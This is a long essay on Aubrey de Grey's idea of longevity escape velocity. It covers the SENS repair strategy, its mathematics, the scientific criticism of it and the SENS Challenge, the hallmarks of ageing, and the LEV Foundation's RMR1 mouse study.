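# Aubrey de Grey on longevity escape velocity and on what AI can do to bring it closer

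## How de Grey arrived at longevity escape velocity, 2000 to 2007

Longevity escape velocity (LEV) is the rate of improvement in anti-ageing medicine at which people's remaining life expectancy no longer falls as they age. Slower improvement only postpones the decline, while faster improvement adds more than a year to remaining life expectancy for each year of research. No country has come close to LEV. The term comes from physics, where escape velocity is the speed an object needs to escape a planet's gravity.

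Aubrey de Grey, the best-known advocate of longevity escape velocity, studied computer science at Cambridge and worked in AI research until the mid-1990s, when he decided that ageing was the bigger problem and that biologists were neglecting it. He told Tim Doyle, in the podcast episode *Aubrey de Grey*, that he learned biology from library books and over dinner with his wife, a geneticist. Cambridge gave him a PhD in 2000 for work on mitochondria and ageing, according to Edge's *Aubrey de Grey*. His present charity, the LEV Foundation, says his central idea, that medicine should repair the damage of ageing instead of slowing its build-up, came to him at four in the morning on 25 June 2000.

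### Seven kinds of damage

De Grey divides ageing into three stages, which he and seven co-authors laid out in *Time to talk SENS* (2002). Metabolism, the chemistry that keeps a body alive, produces toxic by-products. These damage molecules and cells, and the body fails to repair a small part of the damage, which builds up. When there is enough of it, disease and frailty follow.

His plan, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), targets the damage. ("Senescence" means ageing, and "negligible" here means too slow to detect.) The case for it starts from de Grey's observation in *Modest and dramatic human life extension* (2006) that damage builds up throughout life, yet people who look after themselves function well until roughly middle age. So the body must tolerate a certain amount of damage. A treatment that keeps damage below that amount does not have to remove all of it.

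De Grey sorted the damage by remedy, so that one line of attack covers each category:

- Cell loss and shrinkage, where tissues fail to replace the cells that die. He proposes stem cells, growth factors and exercise.
- Senescent cells, which have stopped dividing and harm the tissue around them, and other unwanted cells. The remedy is to kill them. Drugs meant to do this now go by the name of senolytics.
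- Cancer-causing mutations in the cell nucleus, together with epimutations, which alter how genes switch on and off. This remedy is the most drastic of the seven. Cancer cells can go on dividing only if they rebuild their telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten at each division, so de Grey would remove the ability to lengthen telomeres from the whole body. Healthy stem cells would lose it too, and doctors would have to keep replacing them.
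- Mutations in mitochondria, the cell's power plants, which carry a few genes of their own. He would put working copies of the genes for 13 mitochondrial proteins into the nucleus. The mutations would remain but would no longer matter.
- Junk inside cells that the cells cannot digest. Some microbes have enzymes that can break it down, and he would borrow those.
- Junk between cells, such as the amyloid in the brains of Alzheimer's patients. Here the idea is to provoke the immune system into swallowing it.
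- Crosslinks, chemical bonds that tie together proteins outside cells and stiffen the arteries. He proposes drugs that cut them.

It matters whether the list of seven kinds of damage is complete, because any unlisted kind would go unrepaired. As evidence that it is, de Grey pointed out in *The Quest for Indefinite Life II*, published in The Rational Argumentator, that gerontologists had proposed all seven more than 20 years earlier and had added no eighth since. That is decent evidence about damage that harms people at present ages, but it can't rule out damage that would first do harm at 130.

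Most researchers who wanted to do something about ageing in those years hoped to slow it, usually by imitating calorie restriction (feeding animals less than they would choose to eat, which lengthens life in mice). De Grey thought this would disappoint in humans because the gain seemed to be roughly the same in every species studied, six months to a year, which matters far more to a mouse than to a person. He also thought that slowing ageing demands far more knowledge, because it means altering metabolism, which biologists only partly understand. In an article for BBVA OpenMind, he argued that each kind of damage has its own causes and natural defences, which evolution has tuned so that all the kinds become dangerous at about the same age. Slowing one kind would therefore not delay the others.

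De Grey argues that repair avoids most of this. In the same article, which MIT Technology Review reprinted as *Undoing Aging with Molecular and Cellular Damage Repair*, he writes that repair requires an inventory of the damage, which researchers can get by comparing old bodies with young ones. They don't need to know how each item arose or how it leads to disease. He still held this view in 2025, when he gave a talk called *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* whose subtitle included the words "We Don't Need No Stinkin' Theories".

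The argument works for choosing targets, but less well for treating them, since a new enzyme or an altered gene has to go into the same half-understood body. De Grey partly agrees. He told Doyle that combining treatments can produce plenty of surprises because people understand the body so poorly.

### The 10% threshold

De Grey published his first thorough account of escape velocity in June 2004 in *Escape Velocity*, a PLoS Biology essay prompted by a book on the economics of longer lives. He began by explaining that governments calculate life expectancy for a given year as if people spent their whole lives under that year's death rates. But people who are 60 today will face the death rates of 20 years from now when they turn 80. If medicine improves in the meantime, they will outlive the official figure.

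In the age range where most people die, the yearly risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age. Call that rise b. Let r be the yearly fall in the risk at every age, thanks to better medicine. Since a person gets one year older each year, the two work against each other, and the person's own risk grows at b − r per year:

risk after t years = risk now × e^((b − r) × t)

Suppose a 60-year-old has a 1% chance of dying this year. If r is 2%, the fastest fall that the economists under review had discussed, the person's risk at 80 is about 5%. If r is 10%, the risk at 80 is still 1%, and if r is 12%, it is about 0.7%. De Grey called the break-even rate of 10% "actuarial escape velocity". He compared the person to someone who jumps off a cliff with a jet pack. A weak burn delays the landing, but with a strong enough burn the jumper starts to rise.

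If the 12% case continues for ever, the formula implies that about 61% of these people would never die, because a risk that shrinks by 2% a year adds up to a finite total. This result is absurd because the formula leaves out accidents, such as car crashes and drownings, which rejuvenation does not prevent. If accidents killed one person in 1,000 each year and there were no other risk, people would live another 1,000 years on average, which is the scale de Grey had in mind when he wrote of average lifespans above 1,000 years.

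The arithmetic is sound once the floor is included, but the premise is demanding because it requires a 10% fall every year at every age, including ages nobody has yet reached. Recent trends offer little encouragement. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (2026) reports that gains in life expectancy have been slowing, with Western Europe a particular concern. It also notes that northern Italy, Switzerland and parts of Spain are still improving, and that progress against heart disease ended a similar slowdown after the 1960s.

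In the most quoted line of the 2004 essay, de Grey wrote that if death rates fall by 10% a year indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 is probably only 5 to 10 years younger than the first to reach 150. Both may already be alive. He reasoned that people who are already frail when good treatments arrive will spend years at high risk, and most will die before the next improvement. People slightly younger will never become that frail, and little will then prevent them from reaching 1,000.

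De Grey printed no calculation for the 5 to 10 years, but the formula above allows a rough check. Suppose the decline in death rates starts today. How old can someone be and still have a one-in-a-million chance of reaching 150, or 1,000? (The "first" person to reach an age will be a very lucky one, hence the long odds. The sums ignore accidents and assume that the 10% rise continues into extreme old age.)

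| Yearly fall in death rates | Oldest starting age for reaching 150 | Oldest starting age for reaching 1,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92 | 64 | 28 years |
| 11% | 95 | 86 | 9 years |
| 12% | 97 | 93 | 4 years |

At exactly 10%, a person's risk of death stays at its present level, and even a constant risk of 2% a year is far too high for anyone to live nine centuries. The gap shrinks to de Grey's range only when progress is one or two percentage points above that threshold. His claim holds at that rate, which is somewhat faster than the sentence in the essay suggests.

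### Treatments that buy time

De Grey argued that death rates would start to fall five times as fast as the economists had imagined because repair would keep people alive long enough to receive more repair. He set out this argument most fully in *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future* (2007), a chapter of his book *Ending Aging*.

Suppose a treatment makes 60-year-olds biologically 40. By the time they are biologically 60 again, they will be 80, and researchers will have had 20 years to improve the treatment. Going from 60 to 40 divides the yearly risk of death by about seven, and 20 years of ageing multiplies it by seven again. A treatment that could repeat this reduction every 20 years would amount to an average fall of 10% a year, which is the same threshold as before.

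But the same treatment will work less well the second time. De Grey splits damage into "easy" kinds, which the first treatments can remove, and "difficult" kinds, which they cannot. At their first visit the patients carry 60 years' worth of both. When they return at 80, they carry 20 years of easy damage and 80 of difficult. The old treatment might now take off only ten years, so they would need the next one sooner and it would help less, and soon it could no longer hold back ageing. He estimates that first-generation treatments alone would add only 30 to 50 years of life. LEV is the rate at which treatments must improve to outpace this shift towards difficult damage. Only the average rate matters, so a period of fast progress can make up for slower progress later.

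Some damage may be very difficult to repair. Mutations build up in the DNA of ordinary cells throughout life. De Grey left them off his list, apart from those that cause cancer, because he thought they accumulate too slowly to matter until people live several times longer than anyone can now. In a June 2026 model, *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*, median lifespan is 146 to 194 years, about double today's, once every other hallmark of ageing is removed. The estimate assumes no transplants and no treatment that reduces the mutations, so it describes a problem for second-generation medicine more than a fixed limit. But that medicine would be needed a good deal earlier than de Grey expected.

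The scheme suits humans better than mice. De Grey imagines two-year-old mice with a year left to live and a treatment that triples that year. They will need a better treatment within two years, and laboratories can make very little progress in that time, whereas humans would have 20 years. This is why he thinks doubling the remaining life of a middle-aged person is harder than doubling that of a middle-aged mouse, but multiplying it by ten or 30 is easier.

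The argument therefore depends on what researchers achieve in those 20 years, and here de Grey turns from biology to the history of technology. Inventors failed for centuries to build a flying machine. After the Wright brothers succeeded, progress was steady: Lindbergh crossed the Atlantic 24 years later, the first jet airliner followed after another 22, and Concorde 20 years after that. De Grey concludes that refinements, unlike first breakthroughs, are not hard to predict. Aviation may be a poor example, because airlines had retired Concorde by the time the book came out, with no supersonic successor. A similar stall after 66 years would harm patients who need their treatments to keep improving. De Grey also cites computers and the fight against infectious disease, which support his argument better, but none of these cases shows that each round of repair will be as easy to achieve as the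 last.

### What the simulation adds

In 2007 de Grey and the programmer Chris Phoenix tried to estimate how fast treatments for ageing would have to improve. Their paper *A model of aging as accumulated damage matches observed mortality patterns*, in the journal AGE, treats ageing as the build-up of metabolic side-effects that interact with one another. They placed the causes inside the body because lifespan varies rather little with environment. They first checked the model against the ages at which people die in populations well protected from causes unrelated to age, and it matched the spread very accurately. Then they added treatments, mainly ones that repair damage. Once the treatments passed a threshold of effectiveness, a plausible rate of further improvement was enough to extend healthy life indefinitely in the model.

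In *Ending Aging*, de Grey writes that the treatments must double in efficacy about every 40 years at first, and more slowly after that. Doubling efficacy means halving the damage that the treatments still cannot repair, so the initial rate works out to a cut of under 2% a year in that damage. The 10% figure is higher because it measures the yearly cut in death rates, and the risk of death climbs so steeply as damage mounts that a modest reduction in damage can bring a large reduction in risk.

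The model's good fit to real deaths is weaker support than it seems. A 2020 paper, *Exponential increase in mortality with age is a generic property*, describes very simple systems that accumulate damage and repair it less well as they age. If repair declines in a straight line, the death rate rises exponentially, however the damage arrives. Uri Alon, a systems biologist writing in *Molecular Systems Biology at 20* (2025), reports that several groups of physicists have independently reached similar equations that yield the same curve. So a model can reproduce human mortality even if its biology is wrong, but the effect it predicts for a treatment depends on that biology.

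Phoenix and de Grey assumed a rate of medical progress and calculated the resulting lifespans. Their simulation can show how fast repair has to improve. The larger uncertainty is whether laboratories will improve it that fast, or produce a first generation of treatments good enough to start the process, and a better model of ageing bodies would not resolve that.

### Who named it

De Grey took five years to settle on his wording. In a note to *Ending Aging* (2007), he says he first used "escape velocity" in print in a BioEssays paper with five co-authors, *Is human aging still mysterious enough to be left only to scientists?* (2002). He used "actuarial escape velocity" in the 2004 essay, and both "life extension escape velocity" and "longevity escape velocity" in the 2006 paper, which is the text of a talk from the previous year. "Longevity escape velocity" was also in the title of his talk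 at the 2006 Singularity Summit, according to *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed* (2007), and *Ending Aging* abbreviated it to LEV. He has since told Doyle that he coined the term about 28 years earlier. The 2007 note is more reliable, because Doyle's version would put the term in the late 1990s, before de Grey had the idea of repair on which it depends.

Some of the credit may belong to David Gobel, the American entrepreneur with whom de Grey built the Methuselah Foundation, a charity that funds work on ageing. In *An Interview With David Gobel*, published by the news site Lifespan.io in 2018, the interviewer says Gobel was the first to propose the concept, and Gobel does not dispute this. He may well have suggested it in conversation, but the interview gives no early text or date. De Grey's written use of the phrase dates from 2002. The underlying idea is older than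 either man's work on ageing. The novelist Robert Anton Wilson wrote about it in a 1978 magazine essay, *Next Stop, Immortality*.

### *Ending Aging*

In September 2007 de Grey published *Ending Aging*, a book for general readers that he wrote with his research assistant, Michael Rae. The idea of the threshold was already three years old, and the book added the account of easy and difficult damage, the comparison of mice with humans, the 40-year figure, and an argument about money.

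De Grey asks what a philanthropist should think of SENS if it offered people in rich countries only a couple of extra decades, followed by the usual decline. He writes that if he had a few billion dollars, he would hesitate to spend them that way while the same sum could do as much or more for people in poor countries. He thinks the research is morally on a level with the global health work of Bill Gates and Warren Buffett because it could lead to LEV, and so to indefinite life in good health. His case for funding therefore depends on LEV, as his forecast does, and he could not have dropped the concept to please more cautious colleagues.

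De Grey says he could usually persuade other gerontologists that the separate parts of SENS were feasible if he had enough time to go through the details, but they met LEV with what he calls "blank incomprehension". He attributed this partly to their unfamiliarity with the history of technology and partly to fear, since senior researchers who promised a decade or two of extra life did not want the public to associate them with a man who talked about living for a thousand years.

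## The scientific case against him and his replies, 2005 to 2026

De Grey devised SENS in 2000. In a 2011 article, he wrote that no real scientific criticism of it had appeared until 2005 and 2006. He added that the flaws he found in those critiques did not mean SENS "will definitely work". The pro-longevity site Fight Aging! excerpted the article in *Replying to a Critique of SENS*.

### A profile and a joint statement

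The surgeon Sherwin Nuland spent ten hours with de Grey in the autumn of 2004 and described him in Technology Review's *Do You Want to Live Forever?* (2005). Nuland liked him but thought his plan would almost certainly fail. He was glad of that, because he believed that much longer lives would be a disaster for humanity. His scientific objection was that engineers can treat the parts of a machine as separate, but the parts of a body all affect one another, so a bacterial gene or a dose of stem cells may work well in a dish and cause havoc in a person.

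De Grey (2005), in *Aubrey de Grey Responds*, complained that Nuland had never raised this objection with him in person. He wrote that engineers handle interacting systems all the time, and that SENS is designed to manage the interactions through a careful choice of where to intervene. That explains why he prefers removing damage to altering metabolism, but it doesn't show that intervening in the places he chose is safe.

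Doctors have since used antibodies to clear amyloid from the brain, which is close to one of his proposed repairs. In *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (2023), van Dyck and colleagues reported that their antibody removed most of the amyloid and slowed patients' decline modestly, by 27% over 18 months. The body also reacted much as Nuland feared, with brain swelling, usually without symptoms, in about one patient in eight.

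In November 2005, 28 gerontologists led by Huber Warner published a statement, *Science fact and the SENS agenda*, in EMBO Reports. One of them was Jay Olshansky, a specialist in the statistics of lifespan, who had told Nuland he was "a big fan" of de Grey but disagreed with his conclusions. The group wrote that the idea of making old people young within our lifetimes was "so far from plausible that it commands no respect at all" among informed scientists. They accused de Grey of passing off unsupported proposals as scientific ideas, and pointed out that no SENS treatment had ever lengthened any organism's life. They also raised the side effects of deleting telomerase, the enzyme that lengthens telomeres. They told him to seek public research money.

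De Grey replied in the same issue with *Like it or not, life-extension research extends beyond biogerontology* (2005). He did not dispute that none of the treatments had extended life on its own. Henry Ford, he wrote, never warned customers that the parts of a car stay put when someone pours burning petrol on them. The analogy fits his view that all the kinds of damage become dangerous together, but he has since given up this defence. In Freethink's *We need a COVID-scale war on aging* (2025), he says a "torrent" of recent mouse studies has extended life by repairing a single kind of damage, which somehow eases the others. If that is right, the 28 were asking for a reasonable test.

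De Grey had better answers on the details. The statement's signers had said they would be impressed by evidence that the drug now known as alagebrium could reverse some aspects of ageing, and he pointed out that such evidence already existed. The drug breaks crosslinks, and a 2001 trial had found that it made people's arteries more flexible. Its maker halted later trials in 2009 for lack of money, and it never reached the market. He also said that SENS already covered the ageing of the immune system, under cell loss and senescent cells. García-Barranquero and Pérez-González (2025), in *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging*, confirm that the 2002 scheme had nine categories, and that de Grey reduced them to seven by folding immune and hormonal ageing into the others. This weakens his argument that the list must be complete because nobody has added to it, since a new discovery can fit into categories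 that broad without adding to their number.

He called the advice to seek public money "transparently rhetorical", because public funders back work that mainstream scientists think is likely to succeed, and the signers were telling them that SENS was not. He also claimed that equally eminent researchers had refused to sign, and that many of them had come to his recent conference, while none of the signers had.

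Richard Miller, a pathologist who had signed, then wrote a mock letter asking for de Grey's help in making pigs fly. De Grey replied in *Debating Immortality* (2005) that humans already fly without having altered their anatomy, and that a pig needs only an aeroplane to do the same. The tone improved in 2006, when Warner published a second critique, which concluded that SENS was too unlikely to succeed to be worth pursuing. De Grey praised its measured style but rejected its conclusion in *SENS is hard, yes, but not too hard to try* (2006).

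### The SENS Challenge

In July 2005 Jason Pontin, the editor of Technology Review, offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist who could show that SENS was "so wrong that it was unworthy of learned debate". He was frustrated that leading biologists would not write a serious critique of SENS, according to Fight Aging!'s *Technology Review Announces SENS Challenge*. The magazine and the Methuselah Foundation, de Grey's own charity, each pledged half the money.

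The magazine's report on the outcome, *Is Defeating Aging Only a Dream?* (2006), names five judges: the roboticist Rodney Brooks, Anita Goel of the company Nanobiosym, the pathologist Vikram Kumar, Microsoft's former technology chief Nathan Myhrvold, and the genome scientist Craig Venter. None was a specialist in ageing. Three of the five entries met the terms. De Grey wrote a rebuttal to each, the entrants replied, and the judges read all of it.

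Preston Estep, who ran a biotechnology company, submitted the leading entry with eight other researchers, including Kaeberlein. Three of the eight had signed the EMBO Reports statement. *Life Extension Pseudoscience and the SENS Plan* lists 20 signs of pseudoscience in plans to extend life, such as an aggressive timeline, promotion through the popular press and a proposer without relevant training. Many of these signs fit de Grey, but most would also fit an outsider whose ideas were correct.

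Their technical objections are stronger. Removing the ability to lengthen telomeres would take several precise gene deletions in each of trillions of cells, and the best methods of 2006 fell short by many orders of magnitude. Doing so might also backfire, since mice bred without working telomerase died younger and got more of certain cancers once their telomeres had shrunk to human length. De Grey's plan is meant to counter this with fresh stem cells every ten years or so, which those mice never had, but this makes one unproven treatment depend on another.

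Estep and colleagues were equally doubtful about using microbial enzymes to digest the junk inside cells. This junk is a mixture of fats, carbohydrates and damaged proteins, so digesting it would take several enzymes. The body keeps its own digestive enzymes inactive until they reach a place where they can do no harm, but a foreign enzyme might attack healthy parts of the cell for decades. On mitochondria, the critics could point to de Grey's bet with the biochemist Bruce Ames that all 13 proteins would be made from genes in the nucleus, in cultured cells, by October 2005. By the middle of 2006 no one had reported doing this.

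The critics objected most to what SENS leaves out. De Grey had dismissed mutations that do not cause cancer, citing work by Martijn Dollé and colleagues. The critics replied that Dollé's team believed such mutations probably do contribute to ageing. If so, they argued, repairing all seven kinds of damage that SENS targets might have no significant effect on lifespan. The 2026 model of somatic mutations suggests that the critics overstated this risk for a first round of treatments.

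De Grey had also dismissed epimutations, and the dispute over them centred on two graphs. In his rebuttal he wrote that his critics had cited only one study covering three or more ages, and that it suggested epimutation slows in later life. Estep's team answered in *Preston Estep et al. Dissent* (2006) that the levelling-off appeared only in mice with a rearranged chromosome, and that in normal mice, genes that should have stayed silent became more active at every age. They also cited a second study, of human twins of many ages. If they described the graphs correctly, de Grey left out most of the data. But the activity could have risen at every age and still risen more slowly in later life, and neither side had shown whether epimutations do any harm.

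The last dispute was over what counts as engineering. Most of Estep's team had themselves altered the genes of laboratory animals, and said they did so because they could not predict the outcome. They argued that SENS set no intermediate goals, so if the treated mice lived no longer, researchers would have waited three or four years and learned little. Michael Rae, de Grey's assistant, replied in Fight Aging!'s *Further Writing on the SENS Challenge Materials* (2006). He said de Grey wanted to test each treatment against its own kind of damage and then combine them, as the Wright brothers had built and tested their aeroplane piece by piece. That plan is sensible and supplies the intermediate goals, but it also undermines de Grey's timetable, since nobody can know how long the work will take before seeing how the treatments perform.

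### The verdict

In July 2006 the judges decided that no entry had met the test, though they all thought Estep's was the most eloquent. Myhrvold wrote for the panel that SENS was a collection of mostly untested hypotheses, which others were free to doubt. He said he would be surprised if de Grey proved right in most of his claims, but that Estep's team had been too quick to call names. Brooks said of Estep's team that he had "no confidence that they understand engineering". Venter thought the critics had not shown SENS to be unworthy of discussion, but that its proponents had "not made a compelling case for it".

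Pontin paid the magazine's $10,000 to Estep's team anyway, for careful scholarship, and the team gave it to the American Federation for Aging Research. The Methuselah Foundation kept its half. The foundation's director, David Gobel, told Live Science that the payment was "a perversion of the competition", because the challengers had lost. The full prize stayed open to anyone who could do better.

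Estep's team rejected the result. They objected that the judges knew little about ageing research and had not checked de Grey's claims. They also said they had never tried to prove SENS wrong, because an untested plan is extremely difficult to disprove. In remarks that a reader posted as a comment under Fight Aging!'s *On the SENS Challenge Result*, de Grey argued that the judges' inexperience counted in his favour. He said newcomers were bound to doubt SENS because its feasibility lies in its details, so it was all the more telling that the judges still found it worth discussing.

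The verdict established only that scientists could reasonably argue about SENS. The terms put the whole burden of proof on the critics, who could lose even if de Grey produced no experiments. Myhrvold's private estimate was worse for SENS than the formal result, because a plan that needs seven repairs will fail if it is wrong about most of them.

### Did the mainstream adopt his list?

In 2013 Carlos López-Otín and colleagues published *The Hallmarks of Aging* in the journal Cell. It sorted the biology of ageing into nine processes and became the field's standard reference. De Grey has argued that its categories closely match his own. The table compares the nine hallmarks with SENS.

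| Hallmark (2013) | Nearest part of SENS | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Cellular senescence | Senescent cells | Very close |
| Stem cell exhaustion | Cell loss | Close |
| Mitochondrial dysfunction | Mitochondrial mutations | The hallmark is broader |
| Loss of proteostasis (the upkeep of proteins) | Junk inside and between cells | SENS covers only the leftovers |
| Genomic instability | Cancer-causing mutations | SENS omits the other mutations |
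| Epigenetic alterations | Cancer-causing epimutations | SENS omits the other epimutations |
| Telomere attrition | Removal of telomere lengthening | Opposite remedies |
| Deregulated nutrient sensing | None | SENS avoids altering metabolism |
| Altered intercellular communication | Immune and hormonal ageing, now merged into other categories | Partial |

About half the list matches reasonably well, and crosslinks, the seventh item in SENS, have no hallmark of their own. The sharpest conflict is over telomeres. López-Otín's team treated telomere shortening as a cause of ageing and cited mouse experiments in which extra telomerase delayed ageing, whereas de Grey would remove telomerase from the whole body.

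The hallmarks framework also differs from SENS in its aim. To qualify as a hallmark, a process must appear in normal ageing, speed it up when made worse, and "retard the normal aging process" when made better. The last criterion describes slowing ageing, an aim de Grey had spent a decade arguing against. García-Barranquero and Pérez-González find that the hallmarks framework also demands more evidence than SENS. Its proponents want to know how a treatment works as well as whether it reduces damage, while SENS proponents tend to blame thin evidence on lack of funding.

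So the 2013 paper supports de Grey's view that ageing consists of several distinct, treatable processes, a view that was less respectable when he began. It doesn't show that López-Otín's team restated his scheme. Both lists draw on the same decades of laboratory work, so they would probably overlap a good deal even if neither had influenced the other.

### Is ageing programmed?

Both lists assume that ageing is mostly something that goes wrong. Josh Mitteldorf, who writes about the evolution of ageing, thinks the body is partly programmed to age. His evidence includes methylation clocks, which estimate a person's age from chemical tags on DNA that help to switch genes on and off. He wrote on ScienceBlog (2024) that he took the regularity with which these tags change with age as a sign of an ageing program. If he is right, repair treats the program's results without stopping the program.

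De Grey answered in the title of a 2015 article, *Do we have genes that exist to hasten aging? New data, new arguments, but the answer is still no*. The usual argument against an ageing program is that an animal born with a broken one would live longer and leave more young, so natural selection should spread the breakage until the program disappeared. Mitteldorf responds that ageing benefits the group by keeping populations stable, but most evolutionary biologists doubt that this benefit could outweigh the harm to the individual.

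The clocks are weaker evidence than they first seemed. Tong and colleagues estimated in *Quantifying the stochastic component of epigenetic aging* (2024) that random change could account for 66 to 75% of the accuracy of the best-known clock. Random events can track time accurately when there are enough of them, as in radioactive decay. The finding is also a problem for de Grey, because random changes in methylation are epimutations, the kind of damage he left out unless it causes cancer. They may be harmless, as grey hair is, but he can no longer say that they hardly build up.

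De Grey's approach could still work even if aging is programmed. If the program harms people through the damage on his list, periodic repair would still work, though it might be needed more often than he planned. Repair would fail if the program caused harm in some other way, or undid the repairs as fast as doctors made them.

*Inflated expectations* (2024) questions the rush towards treatments. It argues that ageing research lacks a theoretical foundation like chemistry's periodic table, and that humans probably do not share the flexible lifespans of short-lived animals. De Grey made the point about lifespans himself, as a reason to prefer repair to calorie restriction, but the point about theory challenges his belief that repair can do without one.

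### The evidence from life expectancy

Olshansky returned to the argument in 2024 with *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, written with three colleagues and published in Nature Aging. They examined deaths from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States, and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990. They concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100.

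Olshansky and his colleagues defined radical life extension as a gain of 0.3 years of life expectancy per calendar year, roughly the pace of the twentieth century. The longest-lived populations had gained about 6.5 years since 1990, or 0.22 a year. These gains can be converted into the terms of de Grey's formula because the whole pattern of deaths moves later by r ÷ b years annually. With b at 10%, the recent gain corresponds to death rates falling by about 2.2% a year, and the "radical" pace to 3%. Even the pace that Olshansky thinks implausible is therefore less than a third of the 10% that LEV requires.

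A 2025 study by Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, points the same way. It forecasts that no generation born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries will live to 100 on average. But more than half of the slowdown it found comes from smaller reductions in deaths before the age of five, because rich countries have already prevented nearly all of those deaths. That part of the slowdown is not evidence about whether medicine can treat old age.

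De Grey dismisses such papers because they are "all based on the past". He told Freethink that of course there is a natural limit to life without new medicine, but that this limit doesn't show how long people could live with new medicine. His logic is correct, and Olshansky and his co-authors allow for it. They write that radical life extension is implausible unless medicine can markedly slow biological ageing. De Grey and Olshansky disagree mainly about how likely medicine is to do that.

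Many new treatments came into use between 1990 and 2019, including statins, coronary stents and effective HIV drugs, yet life expectancy in the leading countries rose by less than three months a year. De Grey can fairly answer that none of these treatments repairs the damage of ageing. But he is predicting that the first treatments that do will raise life expectancy several times faster than everything doctors introduced in those three decades, and that prediction needs its own evidence.

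De Grey compares the body to a vintage car. Its builders would have laughed at the idea that it could last a century, yet its owner today sees no reason why it should not last another. But most cars of that age were scrapped long ago, and the owners of the survivors can replace any part, including the engine, using a design that people fully understand. Nobody can replace a brain, and de Grey concedes that no one has the blueprints for the body.

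## The mouse experiments, 2022 to 2026

De Grey has looked for that evidence in mice at the LEV Foundation, which he set up in 2022 after his previous charity, SENS Research Foundation, fired him in 2021. The foundation's main project is a series of large studies that give mice several treatments at once. His goal is what he calls robust mouse rejuvenation, a life extension too large for anyone to dismiss, in ordinary mice first treated in middle age. The first study, RMR1, ran from 2023 to 2025 and extended the mice's lives by about four months, a third of what he wanted.

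### Why mice

De Grey wants a result in mice that changes people's minds about ageing. He does not expect to give people the treatments he tests, at least not in the same form. He thinks people cope with ageing by persuading themselves that it is inevitable and even good, which he calls the "pro-aging trance". He admits that 20 years of logic and information have done little to break it.

De Grey sets out a plan for breaking it in *The Mouse That Could Change Everything*. Fewer than a dozen researchers regularly speak to the public about ageing. They avoid predicting when medicine might defeat it, because reviewers could hold a rash prediction against their next grant application. A mouse that lived a year longer than expected would make such predictions safe. The experts would then convince Joe Rogan and Oprah Winfrey, whose audiences would demand action, and politicians who wanted to keep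 their seats would fund a "COVID-scale war on aging". De Grey chose COVID as the model because, as he told a Dublin audience in 2025, the response to it produced a vaccine in under a year, when the previous record was about ten years.

He has some authority on the first step. He said in a 2023 interview, *Aubrey de Grey on LEVF and Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* (Lifespan Research Institute), that he knew these researchers well and had set his target by asking what it would take to make them speak out. The later steps are guesswork. The foundation compares the effect it expects with that of ChatGPT's release, but anyone could try ChatGPT, whereas most people would only hear about a very old mouse in the news, which has already covered plenty of mouse studies. *A protein-blocking drug extended life by 25% in mice* (Mikhail, 2024) covered one in Fortune, and no war on ageing followed. De Grey would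 say that 25% is too little, and he may be right, but nobody knows whether a larger figure would have the effect he expects.

### The target and the deadline

In his 2004 essay, de Grey defined robust mouse rejuvenation as tripling the remaining life of mice from a long-lived strain, with treatment starting at two-thirds of their normal lifespan. He thought researchers would very likely achieve this within ten years if they received perhaps $100 million a year. He was also sure that the announcement would cause "pandemonium", as people changed how they lived and spent in the hope of much longer lives. In a hypothetical scenario published in 2005 on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, he got the money and by 2015 mice were living five years instead of three.

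His current definition requires adding at least 12 months to both the mean and maximum lifespan of a mouse strain that lives 30 months on average, with treatment starting at 18 months of age. The table applies both definitions to such a strain.

| | 2004 definition | Present definition |
|---|---|---|
| Age when treatment starts | 20 months | 18 months |
| Life normally remaining | 10 months | 12 months |
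| Remaining life if treatment succeeds | 30 months | 24 months |
| Average age at death | 50 months | 42 months |
| Life gained | 20 months | 12 months |

The target has come down by 40%, but it is tougher in one respect because it now covers maximum lifespan, which the foundation measures as the average age at death of the longest-lived tenth. De Grey explained in the 2023 interview that a treatment which raises only the mean is probably dealing with only some causes of ageing.

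The foundation is not entirely consistent in how it defines success. LEV Foundation's *Progress at LEVF* (2025) defines it as doubling both mean and maximum *remaining* lifespan. If the longest-lived tenth of mice would normally die at 36 months, they have 18 months left when treatment starts, so doubling that would add 18 months, not 12. RMR1 fell short of both definitions.

The ten years in de Grey's forecast ended in 2014 without the rejuvenated mice or the funding he had said the work needed. That April, Fight Aging!'s *What is Robust Mouse Rejuvenation, and Why Should We Care?* (2014) still put the milestone "a decade or so" away, given the same $100 million a year. De Grey can say that his forecast was never tested because the funding never came, but money was not the only obstacle. He said in 2023 that until a couple of years earlier he had no damage-repair treatments to combine that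 had each lengthened the lives of mice in other people's laboratories.

### How RMR1 worked

Ichor Life Sciences, a contract laboratory in Syracuse, New York, ran the study, which cost $3.5 million. It used 500 male and 500 female mice of the standard laboratory strain, C57BL/6J, and tested four treatments:

- Rapamycin, mixed into the food for the rest of the animals' lives. It imitates calorie restriction, so de Grey included it partly as a yardstick for the other three.
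- A senolytic, made by attaching a sugar to the drug navitoclax. The sugar keeps the drug inactive until an enzyme that is plentiful in senescent cells cuts it off. This should protect healthy cells, especially platelets, which ordinary navitoclax harms.
- Telomerase gene therapy, which a virus carries in through the nose.
- Blood stem cells from the bone marrow of young mice. The recipients first get drugs that drive their own stem cells out of the marrow, to make room.

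Telomerase is a surprising choice for de Grey, whose plan for humans is to remove it from the whole body. LEV Foundation's *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation Study 1* concedes that telomerase therapy may not be practical or especially useful for people in the near term. He chose treatments that other laboratories had reported to lengthen the lives of normal mice, so RMR1 is a better test of combining treatments than of SENS.

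Each sex had ten groups of 50 mice. One group got all four treatments and one got none. Four groups got a single treatment each, to check that the published results could be reproduced, and four got all but one, to show whether the missing treatment helped or hindered the combination. De Grey skipped the six possible pairs because he thought he could work out their results from the other groups.

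Half of the untreated mice received mock treatments, such as a virus without the telomerase gene, and the other half received none. The LEV Foundation (2023) explained when the study began that comparing the two halves would reveal any harm from the delivery method. The single-treatment groups had a similar split.

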